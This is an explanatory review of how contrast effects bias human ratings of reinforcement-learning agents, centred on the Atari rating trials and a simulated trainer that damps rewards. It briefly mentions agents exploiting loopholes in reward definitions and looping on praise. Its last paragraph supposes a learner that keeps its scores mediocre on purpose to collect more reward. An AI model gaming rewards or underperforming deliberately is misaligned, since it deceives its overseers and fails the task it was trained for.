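# Contrast effects in human ratings of reinforcement-learning agents

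## How people score learning agents, and what a contrast effect is

A contrast effect is a shift in a judgement away from whatever the judge saw just before. Psychologists have found contrast effects in many kinds of judgement, from the brightness of a grey patch to the marking of student essays. They also occur when people score the behaviour of computer programs that learn from those scores, and can change what the programs learn.

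Ramesh, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Yesterday's Reward is Today's Punishment*, showed groups of people the same recording of a program playing Pong, a simple video game version of table tennis. The program played passably, and each person scored it from 1 (terrible) to 5 (excellent) without seeing the game's points. People who had just watched a program that had barely begun to learn gave it higher scores than people who had just watched one that played like an expert.

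### Learning from reward

The agents are programs that learn by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. An agent observes the state of its surroundings and takes an action, then receives a reward and observes the new state. Its policy is the rule that links states to actions, usually as a set of probabilities. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses a thermostat as an example. The state is the room's temperature, the actions are heater on and heater off, and the reward is +1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. At first the thermostat switches the heater at random. Over many attempts, heating the room when it is cold and leaving the heater off when it is warm produces more reward, so the policy shifts toward those actions.

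In Pong the state is the picture on the screen, the actions move the paddle, and the reward is +1 for a point won and −1 for a point lost. An episode is one run from a starting position to an end, here one complete game. The rewards of an episode add up to its return, often with a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, that makes later rewards count for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return. The reward is the agent's only information about what its designers want, so an error in the reward changes the task the agent is trained to do.

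Many of the systems in this field use actor-critic learning, which splits the work between two components. The actor is the policy. The critic estimates the value of each state, meaning the return that the agent can expect from there if it carries on as it currently behaves. After each step the algorithm computes

error = reward + γ × (value of the new state) − (value of the old state)

and makes the action more likely if the error is positive and less likely if it is negative. If the critic put a rally at 0.3 points before a stroke and at 0.5 points after it, with no point yet scored and no discount, the error is +0.2: the stroke went better than expected. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, connect this quantity with the advantage of an action, which is how much better or worse the action is than the agent's usual behaviour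 in that state. The same stroke can therefore have a positive advantage for a beginner and a negative one for an expert. A person who watches an agent and comments on its play does something close to the critic's job, which is why several researchers have thought actor-critic methods a natural fit for human feedback.

### Where human judgement enters

Unlike games, most tasks don't come with a score. Writing a reward function for a household robot, for example, is hard because success is difficult to define and agents exploit loopholes in a careless definition. Human judgement can take the place of a written reward function in several ways.

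The most direct method is to use a person's score as the reward. A trainer watches the agent and enters a number, which the learning algorithm treats like points in a game. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, consider this usually impractical because someone has to supply rewards at least once per episode, learning stalls until they arrive, and people struggle to keep their numbers consistent. MacGlashan and colleagues also warn that if a trainer praises the agent along the way, it may settle into a loop that keeps earning praise and never finish the task.

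A reward model is a learned function that predicts human judgements and supplies the training signal in their place, so a person does not have to watch the agent constantly. Researchers can fit one to scores, as in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), where eight people rated recordings of simulated robots. Agents trained on these ratings did only slightly worse than agents trained on computer-generated ones. The people often gave different ratings to recordings with similar returns, which the simulated rater would not do. These differences do not prove a contrast effect, since people also differ in taste and attention. But a reward model that receives only the recording and its score cannot distinguish a low score caused by poor performance from one caused by a much better recording just before it.

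The reward model can also learn from comparisons. A person sees two behaviours, A and B, and picks the better one. The usual statistical model, named after Bradley and Terry, assumes that each behaviour has an underlying worth R and that

probability of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(R(B) − R(A))).

If A is worth 2 and B is worth 1, the rater prefers A about 73 per cent of the time. Worths of 12 and 11 give the same 73 per cent, because the formula uses only the difference. Training then adjusts the reward model until its predicted probabilities fit the choices people made. According to Lambert, developers commonly train language models on relative judgements of this kind and keep any ratings they collect as supplementary data.

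Scores are absolute feedback, meaning that each one rates a single behaviour on a fixed scale. Relative feedback judges one behaviour against another, or against how the agent usually behaves. The distinction is less clear in practice. Kaufmann and colleagues write that a score given in isolation "lacks any grounding", so the rater has to supply a standard. They note that absolute feedback generally depends on some policy that serves as an unspoken baseline. Two people can therefore use the same five-point scale with different baselines, and one person's baseline can change from day to day.

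A comparison puts the baseline on the screen, where the researcher can control it, but that may not be enough. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that the standard method treats all choices as noisy samples from one stable set of preferences. Independent variation in raters' states around that stable centre acts like extra noise, but a persistent shift leads the reward model to learn a mixture of what people prefer in different states.

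### Contrast, assimilation and how to detect them

A performance that a person has just seen can shift their judgement of the next one in either direction. In a contrast effect, the judgement moves away from the earlier performance, so a middling game looks worse after a good one. In an assimilation effect, the judgement moves towards the earlier performance, so the middling game looks better. Bless and Schwarz (2010), in *Mental Construal and the Emergence of Assimilation and Contrast Effects*, give an everyday example of each. People who watch a television show full of very attractive actors find their own partners less attractive afterwards, while people who think about a happy part of their lives report more satisfaction with life as a whole. Bless and Schwarz stress that both terms describe only the direction of a shift, not its cause.

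In their own account of the cause, a judge needs a mental picture of the thing being judged (the target) and another of a standard to compare it with. People form both on the spot from whatever comes readily to mind. Information that goes into the picture of the target produces assimilation, and information that goes into the standard produces contrast. So watching an expert game of Pong could either raise or lower a viewer's rating of a middling game shown afterward. A viewer who thinks the same agent played both games may credit the middling one with some of the expert's skill. A viewer who thinks two different agents played is more likely to use the expert as the standard. The account also implies that a raised standard affects every later judgment made against it, and a rater may score hundreds of clips in a training session.

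These effects are hard to detect during ordinary training because the agent improves, the rater gets tired, and the rater's idea of the task becomes clearer, all at the same time. Researchers had seen trainers give less and less feedback as an agent learned, but MacGlashan and colleagues observe that fatigue could explain this just as well as a change of standard.

The experiments therefore show each participant a context clip of an agent whose competence the experimenter chooses, and then a target clip that is the same in every condition. In a between-subjects design, each participant is randomly assigned to one condition. Participants vary in leniency, knowledge of the game and attention, but with enough of them, random assignment should make the groups differ on average only in the context clip. Since everyone rates the same target clip, a difference between the groups' average ratings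 of it can then be attributed to the context clip.

If each person saw the target twice, once after the beginner and once after the expert, their first rating would influence their second, because people remember their earlier ratings and like to be consistent. What they saw in the first half would also still affect them in the second, and that lingering influence is what is being studied. These problems would remain even though the design might need fewer participants.

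A control group, which sees a middling context clip, helps show whether a gap between the two extreme groups arises because the expert clip lowers scores, the beginner clip raises them, or both. Even with this group, the design measures only the average difference between groups. It doesn't show how far any one person's standard moved or why the ratings differ.

### An illustrative formula

A small formula makes the discussion easier to follow. It is a device for illustration and not a finding from any experiment:

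rating = q + k(q − m)

Here q is the quality of the performance, k is the strength of contrast, and m is the reference level, the standard that the rater has formed from what they have already seen. Suppose a middling performance has q = 3, and k = 0.5. If the rater has seen a beginner and has a reference level of 2, the rating is 3 + 0.5 × (3 − 2) = 3.5. If the reference level is 3, the rating is 3. If an expert has raised the reference level to 4, the rating is 3 + 0.5 × (3 − 4) = 2.5. On a five-point scale, the same performance scores a full point lower after the expert than after the beginner.

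With k = 0 the rater gives purely absolute feedback, unaffected by earlier performances. A negative k produces assimilation. At k = −0.5, for example, the same performance scores 3.5 after the expert and 2.5 after the beginner. The term (q − m) loosely resembles the advantage, since both compare a performance with a standard. The advantage uses the agent's own current behaviour as the standard, while m can come from any agent the rater has watched.

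Under this formula, contrast can also put scores in the wrong order. Suppose a slightly better game, with q = 3.2, follows the expert. Its rating is 3.2 + 0.5 × (3.2 − 4) = 2.8, below the 3.5 given to the weaker game after the beginner. An algorithm that uses both ratings without correction will favour the weaker game. If one rater scores both games against the same reference level m, it cancels when we subtract one rating from the other, and the better game gets the higher rating.

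These errors may not average out over a training run, because an improving agent raises m and so pushes the errors in one direction. The formula doesn't specify whether m comes from the last clip, the best clip so far or a running average. Real rating scales have a maximum and a minimum, and often allow only whole numbers.

### Three readings of a shifted score

If an experiment finds the gap between groups, that gap could have at least three causes, and what a designer should do about it depends on which cause produced it.

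The rater may perceive the performance differently. After watching an expert, the rater notices the middling agent's late returns and missed balls more, and believes the play is worse than they would otherwise have thought. If so, the shift should appear however the researcher asks the question, in a written description or a prediction of the final score as much as in a rating.

The rater may instead see the game just as anyone else would but use the rating scale differently. Someone who has just given the expert a 5 may then use a lower number to mean "average". Long-standing psychological theories hold that context can shift the reference points of a scale. If they apply here, the rater's opinion is sound and only the number is misleading, so a different question about the same clip should show less of the shift. The convenience of this explanation is no reason to assume it. In anchoring,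 a number that people have just considered pulls their next estimate towards it, and some researchers proposed that this happens because the number distorts the response scale, not perception. *Anchoring without scale distortion* reports that the pull was robust but that this theory could not easily explain it. Anchoring is a form of assimilation, so the result does not settle anything about contrast, but it does show that scale use needs its own test.

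The remaining reading is that the rater is deliberately teaching. Animal trainers reward a clumsy attempt from a novice and withhold the treat once the animal can do better. A person who believes that the agent learns from each score may do the same, scoring a middling performance high when it is an improvement and low when it is a lapse. MacGlashan and colleagues use the term "policy-dependent" for feedback that changes with the learner's current behaviour, and they regard it as a useful strategy that algorithms should exploit. This reading depends on more assumptions than the others, because the rater has to think that both clips show the same learner at different times and that the score will reach it. If scores still shift among people who believe they are grading two unrelated, finished programs, teaching cannot explain the shift. Where the rater really is teaching, a correction that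 removes the influence of the earlier clip would also remove part of the feedback the rater meant to give.

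## The Atari experiments: 900 people rate game-playing agents

Ramesh and colleagues ran six randomised trials to find out whether watching one agent changes the score people give to the next. They recruited 150 workers for each trial, 900 in all, through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. All were adults living in the United States, and nobody could take part twice. Each earned $4.50, at a rate of $11 an hour, so a session took about 25 minutes.

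Three of the trials each used a different Atari game. The other three used Pong again, one with the game's score left on the screen and two with more skilled agents in the target clip.

### How the trials worked

Atari video games are a standard test for reinforcement learning, and most people can quickly see whether a game is going well. The researchers informally piloted six games and kept three that people found easy to understand. These were Pong, Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall, and Beam Rider, where the player steers a spaceship and shoots at approaching enemies.

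All the agents learned by an actor-critic method. The researchers recorded them at various times during training and sorted the recordings by score, measured as a percentage of what a state-of-the-art program of the same family could reach in that game. Low-competence agents scored 10 per cent and had barely begun to learn. Moderate agents scored between 40 and 60 per cent. High-competence agents scored 100 per cent and played like a human expert or better. The researchers used two recordings for each level so that the results would not depend on the quirks of a single recording.

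Each recording showed one complete game, which workers scored as a whole. Ramesh and colleagues call a complete game an "action", so their claim that people underrate an agent's actions is about full games, not single strokes of the paddle. Several training systems collect feedback much more often than once per game.

The researchers randomly assigned each worker to one of three conditions. The context clip showed a beginner in the low condition, a moderate agent in the control condition, and an expert in the high condition. Everyone rated the context clip, then watched and rated a target clip of a moderate agent.

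On the rating scale, 1 meant terrible, 2 poor, 3 average, 4 good and 5 excellent. The researchers did not tell workers what counted as good play, because that might have biased their ratings. They also hid the game's score. In an earlier exploratory study they had noticed that people relied on it heavily, and someone training an agent in a realistic setting would have fewer objective measures to rely on.

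Each worker answered two questions about the task and the game, and the researchers later excluded people who had answered wrongly. The group sizes in their results add up to 658, so they analysed about 73 per cent of the people they recruited. This heavy loss left between 31 and 41 people in each group. But the workers answered the questions before they saw any clip, so the context clip cannot have affected who was excluded, and the comparison between groups should still be fair. The people who remained were probably more attentive than the average online worker.

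### Checking the context clips

The experiment could only work if people noticed the difference in competence between the context clips. These are the average ratings they gave, with standard deviations (a measure of how much individual ratings varied) in brackets:

| Game | Low | Control (moderate) | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 1.94 (1.13) | 2.63 (0.94) | 4.50 (0.75) |
| Beam Rider | 2.12 (0.77) | 3.03 (0.80) | 3.68 (0.66) |
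| Breakout | 1.16 (0.37) | 4.06 (0.75) | 4.50 (0.72) |

Raters ranked the agents in the correct order in every game, and all the differences were statistically significant after a correction for making three comparisons. But an agent with about half as many points as another was not rated half as good, and its rating depended on the game.

In Breakout, people gave the moderate agent 4.06, which is "good", and the expert 4.50. With the numbers of people analysed, this difference only just passes the usual threshold for significance after the correction. The high condition, which showed the expert before the moderate agent, was therefore a much milder treatment than the low condition, which showed a beginner that nearly everyone called terrible. In Pong, the moderate agent scored 2.63, much closer to the beginner than to the expert, so the high condition was the stronger treatment.

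### Results in the three games

In all three games, people who had watched a beginner rated the moderate agent in the target clip higher than the control group did, and people who had watched an expert rated it lower. A Kruskal-Wallis test, which ranks all the ratings together to check whether the groups differ, gave p < .0001 for each game. This means that if the context clip had no effect, differences at least this large would occur less than 0.01% of the time.

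Ramesh and colleagues show the average target ratings in bar charts and do not print the numbers for the low and high groups. They do print a statistic called U for each pair of groups, and U can be turned into a measure of how large the effect was. Pair every person in one group with every person in the other. U is the number of pairs in which the person from the lower-scoring group gave the higher score, with each tie counted as half. Newcombe (2006), in *Confidence intervals for an effect size measure based on the Mann-Whitney statistic*, recommends dividing U by the number of pairs to get an effect size. Subtracting the result from 1 gives the figure for the higher-scoring group:

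chance of a higher score = 1 − U / (n₁ × n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups. In Pong, 32 people in the low group and 38 in the control group make 1,216 pairs, and U was 418. So the chance that a randomly chosen person from the low group scored the target higher than a randomly chosen person from the control group is 1 − 418/1,216, or about 66 per cent. If the context clip made no difference, the figure would be 50 per cent. The last column of the table applies the formula to each comparison. These percentages are calculations from the published U values and do not appear in the paper.

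| Game | Who scored the target higher | Group sizes | U | Reported p | Calculated chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Low over control | 32, 38 | 418 | < .005 | 66% |
| Pong | Control over high | 38, 34 | 436 | < .005 | 66% |
| Beam Rider | Low over control | 41, 34 | 465 | < .01 | 67% |
| Beam Rider | Control over high | 34, 40 | 499 | < .0001 | 63% |
| Breakout | Low over control | 31, 36 | 343 | < .001 | 69% |
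| Breakout | Control over high | 36, 32 | 411.5 | < .01 | 64% |

All six comparisons go in the predicted direction and are similar in size. Because the groups are small, each percentage has a margin of error of roughly 13 points, so the differences between games mean very little.

An effect of 66 per cent is moderate. In about a third of pairs (splitting ties evenly), the person who had watched the beginner gave the lower score, so no one could tell from a single rating which context clip the rater had seen. But a learning algorithm uses many ratings, so even a moderate shift can matter if most raters share it. The simulation in the same paper tests how much such a shift can harm training.

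### The control group's benchmark

The most serious weakness of the design is its baseline. Ramesh and colleagues compared the low and high groups' ratings of the target clip with the control group's rating of its *first* clip. The low and high groups had watched and rated a game before the target clip, so they differed from the control group both in what they had seen and in how far they were into the session.

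An agent's position in the viewing order might by itself change its rating. People may start out generous, become bored, or use the first rating to get used to the scale. Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025), in *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, asked 14 people to judge recordings of a robot arm that picked up a soft toy and moved it. Each person saw the robot with a face designed to be cute and with a plain one. The version shown first received an average overall rating of 3.86 out of 5, and the version shown second received 3.35. With so few people, the difference could easily be chance, but a drop of half a point would matter in the Atari trials.

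The same pilot study also seems to show a contrast effect. People rated the cute face cuter if they had seen the plain one first (4.29 against 3.71), and the plain face less cute if they had seen the cute one first (2.43 against 3.14). Eggers and colleagues suggest that people used the earlier robot as a baseline. A general decline and a contrast effect can evidently appear in the same data, so a control group needs to be at the same point in the session as the groups it is compared with.

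Older research on performance appraisal gives another reason for caution. Kravitz and Balzer (1992), in *Context effects in performance appraisal*, had 123 students rate a video of an average lecture after two good lectures, two poor lectures or no other lecture. Half of the students had also rated the average lecture a week earlier. The standard design in the field seemed to show contrast, but two alternative designs showed contrast after poor lectures and assimilation after good ones. The alternative designs also revealed problems with the good-lecture condition, and rating the lecture a week earlier also had an effect. Kravitz and Balzer recommended that researchers stop using the standard design.

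In the Atari trials, the effect of the expert clip looks more doubtful for the same reason. If people generally give lower scores to whatever they see second, the target clip would have lost points in the high group even without contrast. The gap between the expert and moderate context clips was 1.87 points in Pong, 0.65 in Beam Rider and only 0.44 in Breakout, yet the control group outscored the high group by nearly the same amount each time (66, 63 and 64 per cent). If people were marking the target down in proportion to how much better the expert looked, the effect in Breakout should have been much weaker. A general drop for second clips would produce a more even pattern, but the margins of error are too wide to decide between the two explanations.

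A general drop cannot explain the low group's scores, however, because those people also rated the target second and gave it *higher* scores than the control group did. A position effect that is the same for everyone can exaggerate one of the two shifts, but it can't produce both. If second clips do lose points, the beginner clip must have raised scores by more than the table suggests, and if they gain points, the expert clip must have lowered scores by more.

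Comparing the low group directly with the high group avoids the problem, because both rated the target after one other clip. Ramesh and colleagues report this comparison only for the trial in which the score was visible, where the calculated chance is 78 per cent. For the other trials, adding the two gaps together gives estimates of about 79 per cent for Pong, 78 for Beam Rider and 81 for Breakout, assuming that opinions in each group follow bell curves of equal width. The same method gives 77 per cent for the trial with the visible score, close to the reported 78. The evidence that context changes ratings is therefore stronger than the evidence about how much of the change comes from the expert and how much from the beginner.

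The control group also rated a second moderate clip, at the point in the session when the other groups rated their target clip. Those ratings would have been a better benchmark, but the researchers did not use them in their analysis. Comparing the other groups' target ratings with them would show whether the expert clip lowered scores. It would also help to know which of the two moderate recordings each group saw, since one may have been a slightly better game.

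In *Context effects in performance appraisals*, Bravo and Kravitz (1996) used a control group that saw a random context instead of none. They asked 207 students to judge three instructors from written scripts of their conversations with students, with the first two scripts as context and the third as the target. Students judged an average instructor more favorably after poor ones and less favorably after good ones, and the poor ones had the larger effect. This makes it more plausible that the expert's effect in the Atari trials is real but smaller than the beginner's. The size of the effect also depended on how much the students believed that human nature varies, a belief that may not carry over to computer programs.

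### Leaving the score on the screen

If contrast occurs because people are unsure how good a performance is, giving them an objective measure should weaken it. *Comparisons* (Graeber and Enke, 2026) found something similar in economic decisions. The study asked people how much money they would need to complete a given amount of work, and showed them what someone else had been offered and had asked for. The influence of these comparisons fell by more than 40 per cent when people first had to work out their own price for a whole range of workloads.

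Ramesh and colleagues repeated the Pong trial with the same videos but left the game's score visible. The three groups still differed (p < .0001).

| Who scored the target higher | Group sizes | U | Reported p | Calculated chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low over control | 41, 37 | 405 | < .0001 | 73% |
| Control over high | 37, 35 | 588 | .0687 | 55% |
| Low over high | 41, 35 | 319.5 | < .0001 | 78% |

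The expert's influence shrank from 66 to 55 per cent, as one would expect if the score gave people a firmer basis for judging. But the beginner's influence grew from 66 to 73 per cent, perhaps because the score also made it obvious how badly the beginner had lost. Chance could produce either change between two trials of this size, so the visible score may not have affected the strength of contrast. People who can see a running score can still be influenced by the agent they watched before.

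### Better agents in the target clip

The target clips in the main Pong trial came from agents that were 40 per cent of the way through training (4 million of 10 million steps). Two further trials used agents at 60 and 80 per cent (6 and 8 million steps).

| Training completed | Low over control | Control over high | Test across all three groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 66% (U = 418) | 66% (U = 436) | p < .0001 |
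| 60% | 63% (U = 570) | 64% (U = 494) | p < .001 |
| 80% | 56% (U = 672.5) | 55% (U = 644.5) | p = .24 |

The percentages in the two middle columns are calculated as before. At 80 per cent the groups no longer differed significantly. Ramesh and colleagues suspect that by this stage people could barely distinguish the target agent from the expert, so the expert clip provided no contrast. They cannot tell whether the effect was absent or their measure failed to detect it.

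Their explanation covers only the expert clip. A beginner is further from an agent at 80 per cent of training than from one at 40 per cent, so if contrast grows with distance, the beginner clip should have raised the later agent's rating more, but that effect also faded. One possible reason is that people would give a strong agent 4 or 5 in any case, which leaves little room on the scale for the beginner clip to raise its rating.

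The Breakout trial complicates this explanation. Its moderate agent averaged 4.06 in the control group, already near the top of the scale, yet people who had watched the beginner rated it even higher. This was the largest effect in the three main trials. Bravo and Kravitz likewise found contrast in ratings of a good instructor, but not in ratings of a poor one. The steady decline from 40 to 80 per cent may also be partly due to chance, since the margins of error of all three trials overlap. It would be risky to conclude from this one result that raters can be trusted once an agent plays well.

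### Problems with the reported p-values

Some of the p-values for pairs of groups do not fit the U values printed beside them. The clearest case is the comparison between the high and control groups in Beam Rider, where the paper reports p < .0001. With groups of 40 and 34, the reported U of 499 corresponds to a two-sided p-value of about .05 before correcting for ties. Ties are common on a five-point scale, and correcting for them lowers the p-value, but it could not plausibly lower it below .0001. In the Pong trial at 60 per cent of training, the same comparison had groups of 34 and 40 and a similar U of 494, but the paper reports p < .01.

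Some other reported p-values are also hard to reconcile with their U values. In the trial with the visible score, the comparison between the high and control groups has a reported p-value of .0687, but its U of 588 corresponds to about .50. At 80 per cent of training, the two comparisons have reported p-values of .054 and less than .063, but their U values correspond to about .38 and .42. Those larger figures agree much better with the paper's own test across all three groups, which gave .24. The "moderate effect" that the researchers describe for the expert clip when the score was visible therefore has little support, and the two comparisons at 80 per cent were not close to statistical significance.

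This problem has a limited effect on the three main trials. Without a correction for ties, the p-values for the six comparisons range from about .007 to .05. Ramesh and colleagues do not mention adjusting for the number of comparisons, and a strict adjustment would make some of the results non-significant. But for the Kruskal-Wallis tests, the reported p-value follows from the reported statistic in all three games, and the differences between the groups are very unlikely to be chance. The case for a contrast effect rests on those overall tests and on the consistent direction of the six shifts.

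### Why the ratings moved

The trials recorded only a score from 1 to 5, which cannot distinguish a change in perception from a change in how people used the scale. The researchers asked people afterwards how they had made their assessments but do not report the answers.

They also don't report whether people believed the two clips showed one agent at different stages of training or two separate agents. Some of the high scores after the beginner clip may therefore have been deliberate encouragement, which the experiment would still count as a contrast effect.

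All participants rated the context clip as well as watching it, and the two activities can have opposite effects. Graeber and Enke cite perception experiments in which people's estimates moved away from the previous stimulus but towards their previous answer. Someone who has just given an expert a 5 may compare the next agent unfavourably with the expert but still be inclined to give another high number. The net effect in the Atari trials was contrast. The researchers could have separated the two effects by adding a group that watched the context clip without rating it, and might have found a stronger contrast effect.

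Participants never chose between two agents, so the trials do not show whether relative feedback would have avoided contrast effects. A context clip might also influence how people compare two later clips.

### Longer sessions and other raters

Trainers usually watch far more than two games, but the study did not test how the effect of the context clip changes over a long session. The effect might build up, or it might fade once the trainer has seen enough play to form a settled idea of what is good. Ramesh and colleagues note that awareness and experience weakened contrast effects in research from other fields, but their own participants were online workers with no special training in judging agents. The closest test with experienced judges is a study of physicians that used a similar design.

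The Atari trials appear to have no published replication. The nearest later experiment is in *Recency Bias in Task Performance History Affects Perceptions of Robot Competence*, in which Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues showed people six videos of a robot arm collecting furniture parts. The robot succeeded in two videos, partly succeeded in two and failed in two. One group saw the failures first and the successes last, another saw the reverse, and a third saw the failures in the middle. People rated the robot's competence from 1 to 7 after each video and again at the end. The analysis included 53 people.

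If contrast with the previous video had been strong, the order of the videos should have affected the ratings people gave along the way. A partial success should look good after a failure and poor after a success. Suppose failures, partial successes and successes deserve ratings of 1, 4 and 7, and contrast has the strength of 0.5 used in the illustrative formula earlier. The group that saw the robot improve would then give an average rating of 4.25, and the group that saw it get worse would give 3.75. The actual averages were 3.46 and 3.61, a small, non-significant difference in the opposite direction.

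This does not contradict the Atari trials. Each group had only about 18 people, and Luebbers and colleagues compared average ratings across all six videos, including the obvious successes and failures, where contrast can have little effect. Comparing only the partial successes would be a better test. Still, there was no sign that contrast builds up over a short series.

The order of the videos had a much larger effect on what people remembered. In the final survey, people who had seen the robot fail last rated its competence at 2.18, compared with 3.44 for those who had seen it succeed last and 3.56 for those who had seen the failures in the middle. All three groups had watched the same six videos. The final ratings moved towards the most recent performances, while the Atari ratings moved away from the previous one. However, the final survey asked about the robot's work as a whole, and the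 Atari trials asked about a single new game. Researchers who collect one overall score at the end of a session may therefore get a different bias from those who collect a score after every clip.

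## What shifting standards do to an agent in training

A biased score does harm only if it changes what an agent learns, and the people in the rating trials did not train any agents. To estimate the harm, Ramesh and colleagues simulated a trainer that scored less generously as its agent improved, and used it to train agents on four Atari games. They report that performance fell by up to 98 per cent.

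The simulated trainer multiplied the agent's rewards by a shrinking number, whereas people's ratings shifted up or down. Only one of these distortions can by itself change which behaviour earns the most reward.

### How the simulated trainer worked

The agents used advantage actor-critic (A2C), the actor-critic method behind the recordings in the rating trials. They played Pong, Breakout, Beam Rider and Space Invaders, in which the player shoots at rows of descending aliens. Each agent trained for 10 million steps. At every step the simulation took the game's true reward and multiplied it by a damping factor L:

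simulated reward = L(C) × true reward

C is the agent's competence, measured as its highest score in any episode so far. L starts at 1, so a beginner gets the full reward, and falls towards 0 as C rises. When L is 0.3, a stroke in Breakout that used to earn a reward of 1 earns 0.3, even though the stroke is just as good.

Ramesh and colleagues chose this design because agents of this kind improve unevenly. A very good game is often followed by several poor ones, and a trainer who remembers the good game will probably underrate the poor ones. C is a record, so it never falls, and one lucky game lowers every later reward.

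The researchers varied the shape and timing of the decline. L fell either linearly or exponentially as the best score rose. They included exponential decline because Isbell and Shelton, who built an early social agent called Cobot, had seen users' rewards drop exponentially as the agent got better. The simulated trainer updated L at every new high score, every 2 million steps, or only once, halfway through training. This gave six conditions, and a seventh used the true rewards throughout.

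Pong needed a different rule because a lost point gives a reward of −1. The researchers describe a trainer who penalises a beginner's mistakes lightly and a better player's mistakes more heavily. The formula above would do the opposite, since it shrinks penalties along with rewards. The researchers do not give the rule they used instead.

### The results

These are the agents' true game scores, averaged over the last million steps of training:

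| When L changed, and how | Pong | Breakout | Space Invaders | Beam Rider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never (no damping) | 15.4 | 24.2 | 83.1 | 489.4 |
| Once halfway, linear | 16.0 | 40.9 | 99.8 | 988.5 |
| Once halfway, exponential | 4.1 | 0.4 | 57.2 | 121.9 |
| Every 2M steps, linear | 6.9 | 9.3 | 104.1 | 1107.0 |
| Every 2M steps, exponential | 3.8 | 0.4 | 74.8 | 140.4 |
| Every high score, linear | −20.3 | 4.4 | 3.4 | 527.5 |
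| Every high score, exponential | −6.8 | 0.3 | 43.8 | 239.7 |

The 98 per cent figure comes from Breakout, where the score fell from 24.2 to 0.4, or less than one brick per episode. The fall to 0.3 is closer to 99 per cent. A percentage fall is not meaningful for Pong, because its scores run from −21 to 21, but a score of −20.3 means the agent lost nearly every point.

The most extreme loss was in Breakout. In the other two games with positive scores, the worst losses were 96 per cent in Space Invaders and 75 per cent in Beam Rider. The median loss across all 18 damped results in these three games was about half. When Pong is included, 7 of the 24 damped agents outscored the undamped agent in the same game.

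### The researchers' two conclusions

Ramesh and colleagues conclude that an agent learns worse when the trainer's standard changes more often. Among the linear conditions, updating the standard at every high score gave the lowest result in all four games, but updating every 2 million steps gave better results than updating once in Space Invaders and Beam Rider. With exponential damping in Beam Rider, the order was reversed, and the most frequent updates gave the best of the three scores. They also write that infrequent changes had a minimal effect, but a single exponential change halfway through training ruined the Breakout agent.

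The comparison also confounds how often the trainer updates L with when the updates start. An agent gets true rewards for 5 million steps if its trainer updates L once, for 2 million if the updates come every 2 million steps, and only very briefly if they come at every high score. The agents with the most frequent updates therefore also spent the longest time on reduced rewards, and either difference could explain their poor scores.

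They also conclude that larger changes do more damage, so exponential damping is worse than linear. This holds in 10 of the 12 possible comparisons. The two exceptions are Pong and Space Invaders with updates at every high score. In Pong, the exponential agents scored −6.8 and the linear ones −20.3. In Space Invaders, the exponential agents scored 43.8 and the linear ones 3.4. The researchers do not give the rates of decline, so readers cannot check how far L fell in each condition or whether it always fell further with exponential damping.

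The oddest result is that linear damping applied once, halfway through training, beat the undamped baseline in every game and doubled the score in Beam Rider. The two agents had the same rewards up to the halfway point, so only chance could separate them until then. The smaller rewards after that may have helped by making the agent's adjustments smaller and steadier. But repeating a reinforcement learning run with different random numbers often gives very different results, and Ramesh and colleagues do not report how many times they trained each agent or how much the results varied. If each figure comes from one run, even a doubling could be luck. The near-total failures in Pong and Breakout are harder to attribute to luck, because several conditions produced them and the baseline agents played far better.

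### Why smaller rewards can ruin training

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number should not change what the agent ought to do. If each reward becomes L times as large, the return becomes

L × r₀ + γ × L × r₁ + γ² × L × r₂ + … = L × (original return)

so a policy with a higher return than another still has the higher return. This is one of two kinds of change that are safe in every task, as Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved. (The other, which involves numbers attached to states, comes up below.) Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, likewise place positive scaling among the transformations that preserve the best policies.

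After the halfway point, the Breakout agent with a single exponential change received a fixed fraction of the true rewards, so the best way to play had not changed. The agent still ended up at 0.4. The damage must therefore have come from the change itself or from the small size of the new rewards.

Small rewards can be a problem because many actor-critic programs also give the agent a bonus for acting unpredictably, which keeps it exploring. The agent then maximises reward plus bonus, and shrinking only the reward upsets the balance. Skalse and colleagues give the formula for the resulting policy. For a choice between two actions it simplifies to

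probability of the better action = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/α))

where d is the difference in value between the actions and α is the weight of the bonus. Suppose d = 1 and α = 0.1. The agent picks the better action more than 99.99 per cent of the time. If L = 0.1 shrinks the difference to 0.1, the figure drops to 73 per cent, and at L = 0.01 it is 52 per cent, barely better than a coin toss. Ramesh and colleagues do not say whether their agents had such a bonus or how large it was, but it would account for a skilled agent returning to nearly random play.

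A sudden change also leaves the critic out of date. Take an agent that earns a reward of 1 at every step, with γ = 0.9. The critic correctly values its state at 10, and the error that drives learning is 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0. If L now drops to 0.2, the same action in the same state produces an error of 0.2 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −0.8, and the algorithm makes the action less likely although nothing is wrong with it. Other actions in that state receive the same penalty, so the penalties cancel out over many samples, but they add a lot of noise until the critic has learned the new value of 2. A trainer who changes L whenever the agent plays its best game yet can bring the noise back before the critic has adjusted.

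In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) reviews methods that alter rewards during training and finds the same gap in the theory. Existing proofs show that certain changing rewards preserve the best policy, but they do not cover how a neural network learns while the values it is trying to estimate keep changing.

A further problem arises if the trainer's standard depends on the agent's own record, because a mediocre agent can then collect more reward over a long training run than an excellent one. Suppose that L = 1 − C/100 and the agent scores the same in every game. At 50 points a game it receives a simulated reward of 0.5 × 50 = 25, but at 90 points it receives only 0.1 × 90 = 9. A2C would not hold its scores down to exploit this, because it optimises returns within an episode and has no information about how its current record will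 affect rewards in later episodes. A learner that planned across episodes could learn to keep its scores mediocre to collect more reward.

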